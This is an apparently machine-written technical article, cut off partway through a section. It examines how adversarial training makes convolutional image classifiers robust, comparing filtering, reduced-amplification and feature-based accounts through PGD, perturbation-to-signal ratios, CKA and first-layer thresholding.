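# How adversarially trained convolutional networks resist perturbations: the role of the early layers

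## Adversarial training and three accounts of why it works

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. The classifiers discussed here are convolutional networks, which pass the picture through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that for every picture they tried, they could compute a barely visible change that made the network mislabel it. A small change chosen to make a classifier err is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example.

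Adversarial training, the defence that has lasted best, trains a network on pictures that an attack perturbs to fool it during training. Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, point out that attackers have beaten most defences designed from structural insight, and that adversarial training is essentially a black box. It produces a network that resists perturbations without revealing how. One explanation is that the early layers (the first convolution, which reads the pixels directly, and the first one or two groups of layers after it) remove or weaken the perturbation before it reaches the rest of the network. At least two other explanations compete with this one, or perhaps only add to it.

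### The attack and the training objective

A photograph of a frog from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny labelled pictures, has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 values in all. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. The ℓ∞ norm measures a perturbation by its largest single entry, so a budget of 8/255 in this norm lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 steps on the original scale. The attacker could change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and do the same to the other 3,071 values, and a person would still see a frog.

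The ℓ2 norm instead measures the length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If all 3,072 entries change by the full 8/255, that length is about 1.74. The norm, the budget and what the attacker knows make up the threat model. Unless stated otherwise, the attacker here is "white-box", meaning that it knows every weight in the network.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. If each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by εmn. For the frog, that is 8/255 × 3,072, or about 96 times the average weight magnitude, although no pixel value moves by more than about 3% of its range. Changes with random signs would mostly cancel,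 typically moving the sum by only one or two times the size of a weight, which is also why training on random noise gives so little protection. On handwritten digits, the paper's adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of adversarial examples, while a network trained with random noise of the same size misclassified 86.2%.

A real network is not linear, so the best direction changes as the picture changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps:

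$$\delta_{i+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\big[\,\delta_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta_i,\, y)\big)\big]$$

Here x is the clean picture, y is its true label, δᵢ is the perturbation after i steps, and θ is the network's weights. L is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the true label, and its gradient ∇L measures how the loss changes with each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, α is the step size, and the clip brings any perturbation entry beyond ±ε back to the limit. Bakiskan and colleagues trained with ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 10 steps. A perturbation entry that starts at zero can reach its limit in four steps, and the remaining steps let the attack reverse entries whose gradient has changed sign.

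Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a single objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with any perturbation δ in the allowed set 𝒮. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average (𝔼) over pictures and labels from the data distribution 𝒟. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of pictures, then updates the weights on the perturbed batch as if it were ordinary data. Standard training uses the same objective without the inner maximum.

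PGD is not guaranteed to find the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that attacks using only gradients will seldom do much better. Training against weaker attacks works poorly. When Mądry's group trained a wide network against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε, the network classified 95.1% of pictures correctly under that attack but 0.0% under PGD.

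That result shows why robust accuracy, the share of test images a network still classifies correctly under attack, means little unless the attack and the budget are reported with it. It is also an upper bound, since a stronger attack can only lower it. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' wide network scored 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 3.5% under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255 after standard training, and 87.3% and 45.8% after adversarial training. The best model listed in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at the same budget under AutoAttack, a harder test that the public leaderboard *RobustBench* uses as its standard. AutoAttack combines four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists as two refinements of PGD, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

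### Parts of a convolutional network

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. The grid of results from one filter is a channel, so a layer with 64 filters has 64 channels, and each filter in the next layer normally takes all 64 as input. The stride is the distance a filter moves between positions, so a stride of 2 halves the height and width of the output. AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, begins with 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels at stride 4. Networks for CIFAR-10 mostly begin with 3 × 3 filters at stride 1, so each first-layer output depends on a patch of only nine pixels.

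The weighted sum then passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a ReLU can never enlarge the difference between two inputs. When both inputs are negative, it erases the difference.

Many networks also use batch normalisation, usually between the convolution and the ReLU. It subtracts a channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. When a channel varies little, its standard deviation is small, so the division enlarges both the signal and the perturbation.

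A stage is a series of consecutive layers that work at the same height and width. In a typical CIFAR-10 network, the resolution falls from 32 × 32 in the first stage to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and then 4 × 4, while the number of channels rises. A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, so a perturbation in the input passes through unchanged even if the layers output zero. To remove it, the layers must compute something that cancels it.

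VGG networks (2014) are stacks of 3 × 3 convolutions. ResNets (2015) add residual connections. WideResNets (2016) are ResNets with more channels per layer, and their names give depth and width, so WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and ten times the basic number of channels. Width helps adversarial training, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that WideResNets hold several of the top places on the RobustBench leaderboard. Most experiments on individual layers used much smaller networks. Bakiskan and colleagues chose a ResNet with 11.2 million weights and a VGG with 14.7 million to keep the number of training runs manageable.

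The datasets differ enough in scale that a finding on one may not carry over to another.

| Dataset | Content | Image size in pixels | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 100 |
| Imagenette | Easily told-apart subset of ImageNet | varies; often 160 × 160 or 224 × 224 after cropping | 10 |
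| ImageNet | About 1.28 million colour photographs | varies; usually 224 × 224 after cropping | 1,000 |

Perturbation budgets also differ between datasets. Mądry and colleagues allowed ε = 0.3 on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is black or white. That is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. RobustBench uses 4/255 on ImageNet.

### Three accounts

The **filtering** account holds that adversarial training turns the early layers into a filter that removes most or all of the perturbation, so the later layers work on a nearly clean picture. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) attributes susceptibility primarily to early layers and low-level feature extraction. One obvious way to build such a filter is for first-layer units to output zero until their input passes a cut-off, so that small changes below the cut-off have no effect. Another is to average neighbouring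 pixels, so that fine-grained changes cancel.

Either way, a white-box attacker computes the gradient through the whole network, including the filter, and looks for a perturbation that the filter doesn't block. The filter therefore has to leave no effective perturbation within the budget, which is a much stronger requirement than blocking the noise that defeats an undefended network.

If the account is right, an adversarially trained network should differ from a standard one in the first layers, and the later layers should add little to the difference. Robust early layers should also protect later layers trained only on clean images, while a network with standard early layers and robust later ones should remain vulnerable to perturbations.

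**Less amplification.** The second account is that adversarial training makes layers amplify perturbations less, which doesn't require any layer to act like a filter. Szegedy and colleagues had already supplied the arithmetic in 2013. Layer k can multiply the length of a change in its input by at most a constant Lₖ, so a network of K layers can multiply it by at most L₁L₂…L_K. For AlexNet they computed bounds of 2.75 for the first convolution, between 7 and 11 for the other four, and between 3 and 4 for the three final layers, which gives a product of nearly 800,000. An actual perturbation need not come anywhere near that limit, since the worst case would have to occur at every layer at once, but the product shows how modest gains compound. Reductions compound too, so reducing the gain of each of the eight layers by a fifth would lower the total to about 17% of what it was.

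Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, made the link to adversarial training exact in one setting. Near a picture x the network behaves almost like a matrix, its Jacobian J(x), which converts small input changes into changes of the logits, the raw class scores. Its largest possible gain is

$$\|J(x)\|_{p,q} = \max_{\|v\|_p = 1} \|J(x)\,v\|_q$$

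where v runs over input directions of length 1 in the ℓp norm, and the ℓq norm measures the resulting change in the logits. Roth and colleagues proved that PGD-based adversarial training is equivalent to adding a penalty on this gain, provided the attack loss is the ℓq distance between the clean and the perturbed logits. Mądry and colleagues used cross-entropy loss, which the proof does not cover. And the Jacobian is a product over all layers, so the penalty can be met by lowering the gain anywhere.

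If this account is right, the gap between the two kinds of network should widen gradually with depth. Swapping a few layers between them should transfer some robustness, roughly in proportion to how much those layers had lowered the gain, whether they are early or late.

**Different features.** The third account moves attention from the size of the perturbation to what it carries. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f from pictures to numbers. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, that is, if 𝔼[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the attacker has done the worst the budget allows:

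$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

for some γ > 0, where Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations and "inf" picks the lowest value among them. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. Standard training exploits both kinds, because both lower the loss. Adversarial training makes the non-robust kind a liability, since the attack can flip it on every training picture.

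Ilyas and colleagues showed that such features exist. They perturbed training pictures until a standard network assigned them to another class, relabelled them as that class, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network did well on ordinary test pictures, so the perturbations carried real information about the classes. But not all perturbations do. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found that many of the weaker ones exploit quirks of one particular trained network, and that adversarial training protects against these too. An explanation based on features alone is therefore incomplete, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for.

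If adversarial training changes which features the network relies on, a perturbation may reach the deep layers at close to full strength but do little damage there, because the final decision gives little weight to the features it alters. In that case, later layers retrained on clean images should return to non-robust features wherever these are still available, and lose their robustness even if the early layers are robust.

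A first layer that blurs fine texture is evidence for all three accounts: it weakens fine-textured perturbations, deprives later layers of features that depend on fine texture, and has low gain in those directions. The drop in clean accuracy doesn't distinguish the accounts either. Bunzel puts it at 7.6 percentage points on average for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, compared with standard models of the same or a similar architecture, but discarding image detail would lower accuracy whether it is described as filtering or as a choice of features.

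### What "remove" can mean

Much of the disagreement over filtering is about what it means for a layer to have "removed" some of a perturbation. If h(x) is the layer's activation, its output for the picture x, then the perturbation at that layer is h(x + δ) − h(x). Removing some of it could mean three things.

The difference may shrink in absolute terms, with a lower norm than it had in the pixels. This alone means very little, because the norm depends on how the layers are scaled. In a ReLU network without normalisation, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged but makes the perturbation between those two layers ten times as large.

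The perturbation may shrink relative to the signal, and measuring it this way removes the problem of scale. The usual measure, the perturbation-to-signal ratio, divides the norm of the difference between the perturbed and clean activations by the norm of the clean activation h(x). For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values typically around 0.5, a full ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 is about 6% of the signal at the input.

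Alternatively, the ratio may grow, but less than in a standard network. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after the first stage the ratio has risen from 6% to 10% in an adversarially trained network, compared with 50% in a standard one. The adversarially trained network has limited the growth far better, but it has not removed any of the perturbation in the relative sense.

Noise in activations is also hard to compare between networks. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, found this noise easy to see but hard to quantify, because changing the architecture or training method tends to change the size and distribution of all the activations at once. A ratio corrects only for overall size, so a perturbation spread thinly over harmless channels scores the same as one of equal norm concentrated in the channels that determine the label.

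If the early layers literally filter out the perturbation, the ratio must fall below its value in the pixels within those layers. Slower growth of the ratio in the adversarially trained network is weaker evidence. Lower amplification would explain it equally well, unless nearly all of the difference between the two networks arises in the first few layers.

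## Tracking a perturbation from layer to layer

Researchers can test whether the early layers shrink a perturbation relative to the signal by passing a clean image and its perturbed version through the same network and comparing the activations at each layer. They can compare the activations by size, by direction, or by the pattern they form across many images.

### The perturbation-to-signal ratio

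Bakiskan and colleagues compared sizes. For layer l, with activation hₗ(x), the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is

$$\mathrm{PSR}_l = \frac{\|h_l(x+\delta) - h_l(x)\|_p}{\|h_l(x)\|_p}$$

A CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 values have a root-mean-square of 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of about 27.7. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a norm of about 1.74, so the PSR in the pixels is about 0.063. In decibels, calculated as 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, this is about −24 dB. A tenfold increase in the ratio adds 20 dB, and a doubling adds about 6 dB.

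If a layer doubles the norm of the signal and multiplies the norm of the perturbation by six, the perturbation-to-signal ratio triples to 0.19, or −14.5 dB.

The starting value varies from picture to picture. A dark picture with a root-mean-square of 0.1 starts at 0.31, or −10 dB, under the same perturbation. Bakiskan and colleagues therefore computed the ratio for each picture and plotted its distribution and mean at each layer.

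Rescaling the values in a layer doesn't change the PSR, but shifting them does. Many networks, including the ones Bakiskan's group trained, start by normalising the picture, which usually means subtracting the average value of each colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes much of the signal and none of the perturbation. With a standard deviation of 0.25, which is about right for CIFAR-10, the PSR rises from 0.063 to 0.125 before the first learned layer. A claim that a layer brings the PSR below its input value is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the input is the raw pixels (−24 dB) or the normalised ones (−18 dB). Batch normalisation can cause similar jumps deeper in the network, because it also subtracts a mean.

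Where in a layer the ratio is measured also matters. Bakiskan and colleagues measured it after each convolution and list batch normalisation as a separate layer, so the measurement comes before the ReLU. If the first layer's ReLUs erase part of the perturbation, the effect first appears at the second convolution.

The choice of norm also changes the PSR. If 100 units each output 1 on the clean picture, a perturbation that changes one unit by 5 has a PSR of 0.05 in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up absolute values, but 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. If the same total change is spread evenly over all 100 units, the PSR is 0.05 in both norms. Curves computed in different norms therefore can't be compared point by point.

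### How much one layer can add

The limit on how much a layer can enlarge a perturbation, which Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet, comes from the layer's weights. If the layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a bias, the bias cancels when we subtract the clean output from the perturbed one. That leaves W times the incoming perturbation, which the ReLU cannot enlarge. Writing δₗ for the perturbation after layer l, we get

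$$\|\delta_l\|_2 \le \sigma_{\max}(W_l)\,\|\delta_{l-1}\|_2$$

where σ_max, the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. For a convolution, W is the large matrix that carries out the whole sliding operation, not the small array of filter weights.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to argue for regularising each layer by a different amount. Its network is small and fully connected, and it classifies records of network traffic, so the results are not evidence about convolutional networks. The paper's claim that a layer amplifies the incoming perturbation when its spectral norm is above 1 is too strong, because a norm above 1 only makes amplification possible. A norm below 1 does guarantee that the perturbation shrinks.

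The bound can be loose. Suppose a layer has 3,072 inputs, stretches one direction by a factor of 6, and shrinks every other direction by half. The bound is 6, but a random perturbation lies almost entirely in the other 3,071 directions, so the layer typically multiplies its length by about 0.51. An attacker who knows the weights can find a perturbation that the layer amplifies more than a random one. But PGD maximises the loss at the output rather than the gain of one layer, and the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the direction that the next layer stretches most.

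Residual connections make the bound even less useful. If the layers inside a residual block can stretch a perturbation by at most a factor of L, the bound for the whole block is 1 + L, because the block adds its input back. This is never below 1, so the bound cannot show that a block shrinks the perturbation, even when the block cancels it completely. The bound also covers only the numerator of the PSR. A layer that stretches the perturbation sixfold triples the ratio if it doubles the signal, but multiplies the ratio by twelve if it halves the signal.

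All of a layer's singular values (the stretch factors along its separate directions) together give more information than the largest alone. *Structural Defense Techniques in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Bakiskan, 2022) plotted them for individual convolutional layers, as fractions of the largest, to compare standard with adversarial training. But in a joint paper the same year, Bakiskan and colleagues wrote that extensive experiments on the structure of weights and activations had yielded no clear guidelines that applied across their architectures. Finding out what happens to a real perturbation seems to require sending one through the network.

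### Error amplification in a standard network

Liao, Liang and colleagues had already done this in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), with essentially the same ratio in the ℓ1 norm. They used a pretrained convolutional network, Inception v3, as their classifier and did not train it adversarially. They placed a second network in front of it, a denoiser trained to turn perturbed ImageNet pictures back into clean ones, pixel by pixel.

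For perturbations of up to 16/255, the denoiser cut the average pixel error by more than 60%, from 0.0437 to 0.0164. But the classifier's accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4% without the denoiser to 13.8% with it.

To see why, Liao and colleagues tracked the ratio through the classifier, averaging over 30 pictures, for attacked pictures, denoised pictures, and, as a baseline, pictures with Gaussian noise. The denoised pictures started with a much smaller perturbation than the attacked ones, but the remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer. At the top, it was close to the level for the attacked pictures and far above the level for Gaussian noise. They called this the error amplification effect.

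Two other denoisers in the same paper show this more clearly. A cruder one left more than twice as much pixel error (0.0360), yet accuracy under attack rose to 36.7%. Another, which Liao's group trained to restore the classifier's logits instead of the pixels, raised accuracy to 69.2%. Its output images contained more pixel noise than the attacked images it was given, but at the classifier's final layer the perturbation was near the level of random noise.

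The attacks in these tests targeted the classifier alone, so the accuracy figures don't measure security against an attacker who knows about the denoiser. The comparison between the denoisers is still valid, because all of them processed the same attacked pictures.

This evidence complicates the filtering account. An early layer could remove most of a perturbation's norm and still barely protect the network, if what remains lies in directions that later layers amplify. It could also protect the network well while leaving the norm high. Bakiskan and colleagues suggest that quick PSR calculations for the early layers may reveal more about how a layer operates than exhaustive tests of accuracy. They may be right about how a layer operates, but Liao's denoisers show that the size of a perturbation near the input can be a very poor predictor of the network's final answer.

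### The ratio after adversarial training

Bakiskan and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks with a stronger attack than the one used in training. It took 100 PGD steps of 1/255 from a random start, within the usual budget of 8/255. They report that the perturbation "blows up" as it passes through the standard network, while adversarial training limits its growth. The gap between the two networks widens quickly in the early layers and more slowly in the later ones.

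Bakiskan's group contrasts the ratio's growth in one network with its more restrained growth in the adversarially trained one. Their measurements begin after the first convolution, and they never claim that the ratio in the adversarially trained network falls below its value in the pixels, as it would if the network literally removed the perturbation. In his thesis, Bakiskan notes that adversarially trained networks still lose a good deal of accuracy under attack, which he takes as a sign that they don't reject the perturbation completely. The published PSR results therefore support limited growth, but they don't establish whether the ratio ever drops below its starting value.

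In decibels, the gap at any depth is the starting gap plus the sum of the differences in gain up to that point. If every layer of the adversarially trained network had a gain 2 dB lower than its standard counterpart, the gap would grow linearly with depth. If a filter in the first few layers produced the whole gap, the gap would open there and then stay constant. Bakiskan and colleagues describe a pattern between these two, with the largest contributions per layer coming early and smaller ones continuing to the end.

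This fits their conclusion that all layers contribute and early layers contribute more. It doesn't fit the idea that the early layers act purely as a filter and the later layers behave as they do in a standard network. Some doubt remains, because a layer's gain depends on the perturbation that reaches it as well as on its weights. A later layer with unchanged weights might amplify less because the early layers had removed the components it amplifies most.

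The evidence is also thin for such a fine distinction. The group ran each experiment only once because there were so many networks, so the curves have no error bars across training runs. The discussion of the ratio also does not separate the ResNet from the VGG. A steep early rise in the gap would probably hold up despite that kind of variation, but the exact point at which it slows down is less certain.

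### Similarity between clean and perturbed activations

Another approach is to ask whether the activation still points in the same direction. The cosine similarity of a clean activation a and a perturbed activation b is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 if they point the same way, whatever their lengths, and 0 if they are at right angles. If a perturbation is at right angles to the signal and has a PSR of r, the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed signals is 1/√(1 + r²), which is 0.998 for r = 0.063 and 0.71 for r = 1.

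By this formula, when the PSR grows tenfold from 0.01 to 0.1, the cosine falls only from 0.99995 to 0.995, a change too small to see on most plots. The PSR can therefore grow rapidly in the first few layers while the cosine stays near 1.

Low cosine values can also be misleading. After a ReLU no activation is negative, so even unrelated vectors point in partly the same direction. If the inputs to the ReLUs are independent Gaussian values with mean zero, the expected cosine for long vectors is 1/π, or about 0.32. A cosine of 0.4 between a clean activation and a perturbed one could therefore mean that almost nothing specific to the picture has survived. A sensible baseline is the cosine between the activations for two different clean pictures at the same layer.

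Most comparisons by depth use centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead, which works on a whole set of pictures at once. Let each row of the matrix X hold one clean picture's activation at some layer, and let the same row of Y hold its perturbed version. First subtract the average row from each matrix. The products K = XXᵀ and M = YYᵀ are then tables with one entry for each pair of pictures, recording how similar their activations are. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables:

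$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the perturbed images relate to one another exactly as the clean ones do, up to a common scale. As *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) explains, the score doesn't change if we multiply all activations by the same factor or apply an orthogonal transformation, such as a rotation or a reordering of channels. This is convenient for comparing two networks, since the order of channels is arbitrary, but less so for studying an attack on one network, where the next layer applies fixed weights to each channel.

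In an extreme case, the CKA can be exactly 1 even though the network gets every picture wrong. Suppose a layer has one unit that responds to cats and one that responds to dogs, and an attack swaps the cats' activations with the dogs'. The perturbed cats still resemble one another and still differ from the perturbed dogs, so the CKA doesn't change. Adding the same large vector to every picture's activation would also give a CKA of 1, because CKA centres the activations, but the PSR could be enormous.

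In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) used CKA to compare each layer's activations on clean pictures with its activations on perturbed ones. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ordinary supervised learning and with two forms of contrastive learning. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar activations to matching pictures, such as two altered versions of one photograph, and different activations to the rest.

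In all the standard-trained networks, the clean and perturbed activations differed substantially, most of all towards the end of the network. After adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the two sets of activations were much more alike. When Ghofrani and colleagues increased the budget, the similarity rose further, mainly in the later layers. They present this as confirmation of a 2022 result by Cianfarani and colleagues, whose study focused on supervised learning.

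Unlike in the others, similarity dropped in the intermediate layers of one of their networks. This network had learned its features by adversarial contrastive learning without labels, and its classifier was then trained on clean pictures. It was also less robust than the others. Further adversarial training of the whole network reduced the drop and improved its robustness.

The paper concludes that greater similarity, especially in the late layers, improves robustness. But its experiments changed the training, which could have raised both similarity and robustness without one causing the other. The effect could also originate in the early layers even though it is concentrated in the late ones. CKA is poorly suited to finding the layer where a perturbation starts to cause problems, because a small early perturbation hardly changes the score, and amplification makes it large enough to register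 only in the late layers.

Evidence is mixed on whether CKA results hold under other similarity measures. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) checked an earlier CKA finding that different networks' activations become more alike as the networks become more robust, and found the same trend with other similarity measures. That finding concerns similarity between networks, not between one network's activations on clean and perturbed inputs.

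*Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) used frame CKA, a variant of CKA that is more sensitive to small-scale structure. With frames built from altered copies of pictures, it found that adversarial training made a network's layers differ more from one another, whereas Ghofrani and colleagues, using ordinary CKA, found that it made them more alike. The two studies used different models, so the measure may not be the only reason for the disagreement, but the conflicting results are a reason not to rely on any single heat map.

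### Plots of feature distributions

In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel asked whether attacked pictures produce kinds of activations that clean pictures never do. They took the output of each of the four main blocks of a ResNet-50, which at a single position in the picture is a vector with one value per channel. They drew 100 such vectors at random from each of 1,000 pictures and plotted the clean and perturbed vectors together using t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close.

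In the standard-trained network, the two clouds of points already differed after the first block and barely overlapped after the fourth. This held even for vectors that probably came from the background of the picture, where one might expect an attack on the label to change little. So the attack had produced activations unlike those of any clean picture, rather than simply making the activations of a cat look like those of an ordinary dog.

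In the adversarially trained network, the clouds overlapped at every depth, and even their dense regions coincided. Siddiqui and Breuel saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and with two other dimensionality reduction methods, UMAP and TriMap.

This is the most direct evidence so far that something differs as early as the first block. But t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods rather than distances, so the width of a gap on the plot and the size or density of a cloud have no fixed meaning. Changing the setting that controls how many neighbours count as close can also split or merge clusters. UMAP and TriMap have different objectives, so their agreement with t-SNE is reassuring, but they also distort distances to fit the data onto a plane. Training a simple classifier at each depth to distinguish clean vectors from perturbed ones, and reporting its accuracy on new pictures, would measure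 the separation without depending on the layout.

Pooling the vectors also discards the information about which perturbed picture came from which clean one. If an attack moved every cat's vector to where a dog's had been, and the reverse, the clouds of clean and perturbed vectors would still coincide, as in the CKA example. Siddiqui and Breuel think something like this happens, because their adversarially trained networks still failed on some perturbed pictures even though the distributions matched. They infer that the successful attacks turn one normal-looking activation into another. If they are right, matching clouds are evidence that the abnormal activations are gone, but not that the network has removed the perturbation.

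### Direction, choice of attack and random noise

The same gap between size and harm is easy to calculate at the final layer. Suppose the classifier prefers class a to class b by a margin m, and the weight vectors for the two classes are w_a and w_b. The shortest perturbation of the last activation that closes the margin has length

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \frac{m}{\|w_a - w_b\|_2}$$

If the signal has norm 10, the margin is 0.5 and the weight difference has norm 2, a perturbation of length 0.25 (a PSR of 0.025) is enough to close the margin. But a perturbation 40 times as long changes no score if it is at right angles to all the class weight vectors.

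In earlier layers, the gradient of the margin with respect to that layer's activations takes the place of w_a − w_b, at least for small perturbations. Reporting both the perturbation's norm and its component along this gradient would help to distinguish filtering from a change of features. Filtering lowers the norm, whereas a change of features need only shrink the component along the gradient.

Researchers usually attack each network with perturbations computed against that network. This is the right way to measure robustness, since an attacker would do the same. But it makes layers harder to compare across networks, because both the network and the perturbation change.

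The effect may be large. Under the 100-step attack, Bakiskan and colleagues recorded an average loss of about 38 for their standard ResNet and about 1.6 for the adversarially trained one. With ten classes, a loss above 2.3 on a picture means that the true label has a probability below one in ten, so some other label must be more probable. The attack therefore keeps pushing the standard network's activations long after it has changed the label, which presumably accounts for some of the gap in the deep layers.

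There are at least two ways to correct for it. One is to stop each attack as soon as the label changes and compare the networks at that point. Another is to also test each network on the perturbations computed against the other. If the early layers of the adversarially trained network shrink only the perturbations computed against the standard network, they are removing an attack that no informed attacker would use. If they also shrink perturbations computed against their own network, the case for filtering is much stronger.

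The comparison also needs a control with random noise of equal norm. Without it, we can't tell whether a layer amplifies adversarial perturbations in particular or small changes in general. Liao and colleagues included this baseline for a standard network and found a large difference between adversarial perturbations and noise at the top layer. Bakiskan and colleagues describe no such baseline for their adversarially trained network.

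For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a good random control adds or subtracts 8/255 at every value, with random signs. This noise matches a full-size perturbation in both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 norm, whereas Gaussian noise with the same ℓ2 norm exceeds the budget at many pixels. However, the random signs vary independently from pixel to pixel, so a filter that averages 3 × 3 patches reduces the noise to a third of its size, but would shrink an adversarial perturbation made of smooth patches much less. Adding perturbations computed for other pictures to the test picture would preserve more of the typical adversarial texture. If a layer shrinks these perturbations and the random noise about as much as it shrinks the picture's own perturbation, it is probably a general smoother. If it amplifies only the picture's own perturbation, the attacker has found a direction that the layer does not suppress.

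Even with these controls, a curve of ratios shows how a perturbation changes through a trained network but not which layers are responsible, because the ratio at each layer also depends on all the layers before it. Nasir and colleagues treat a high ratio as a sign that the layer itself amplifies the perturbation, but the layer might be passing on growth from several layers earlier. Dividing by the previous layer's ratio isolates the layer's own contribution for the input it received, but doesn't show what it would contribute if earlier layers had different weights and so gave it a different input.

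Adversarial training changes all the layers together, and each adapts to the others. Finding out which changes matter requires altering some layers while holding the rest fixed, as partial adversarial training does. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* uses experiments of this kind to support its claim that the change in low-level features is both necessary and sufficient for robustness. The distribution plots alone could not support that claim.

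## Thresholding in the first convolution

Only the first convolution has a known limit on the perturbation it receives, because the perturbation budget applies directly to its input pixels. For any filter and clean image, we can therefore calculate whether an allowed perturbation could change the output of the ReLU that follows.

### How a cut-off blocks a perturbation

For a filter with weights wⱼ and bias b, let z be the pre-activation, the value that the ReLU takes as its input at one position. The bias cancels in the difference between the perturbed and clean pre-activations, and no entry of the perturbation is larger than ε, so

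$$|z(x+\delta) - z(x)| = \Big|\sum_j w_j\delta_j\Big| \le \epsilon \sum_j |w_j|$$

The attacker reaches this limit by following the signs of the weights, as in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues. If the clean pre-activation is below zero by at least this much, no allowed perturbation can raise it above zero, so the ReLU outputs zero with or without the attack.

If a filter's absolute weights sum to 1.5 and ε is 8/255, a perturbation can shift its pre-ReLU value by at most 0.047. A clean value of −0.10 can rise only to −0.053, so the ReLU still outputs zero. A clean value of +0.30 can range from 0.253 to 0.347, and the ReLU passes on the whole change. A clean value of −0.02 produces an output of zero without the attack and up to 0.027 with it.

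The unit stays at zero as long as the perturbation budget does not exceed the value's distance below zero divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Doubling all the weights and the bias doubles both quantities, so this limit does not change. For the value of −0.10, the limit is 0.067, or about 17/255.

Batch normalisation before the ReLU moves the cut-off but leaves the argument intact. After training, its mean μ, standard deviation s, scale g and shift h stay fixed. If g is positive, the ReLU outputs zero whenever the filter's output is below

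$$c = \mu - \frac{h\,s}{g}$$

and no perturbation gets through if the clean output is below c by at least ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The filter weights alone therefore don't reveal where the cut-off is.

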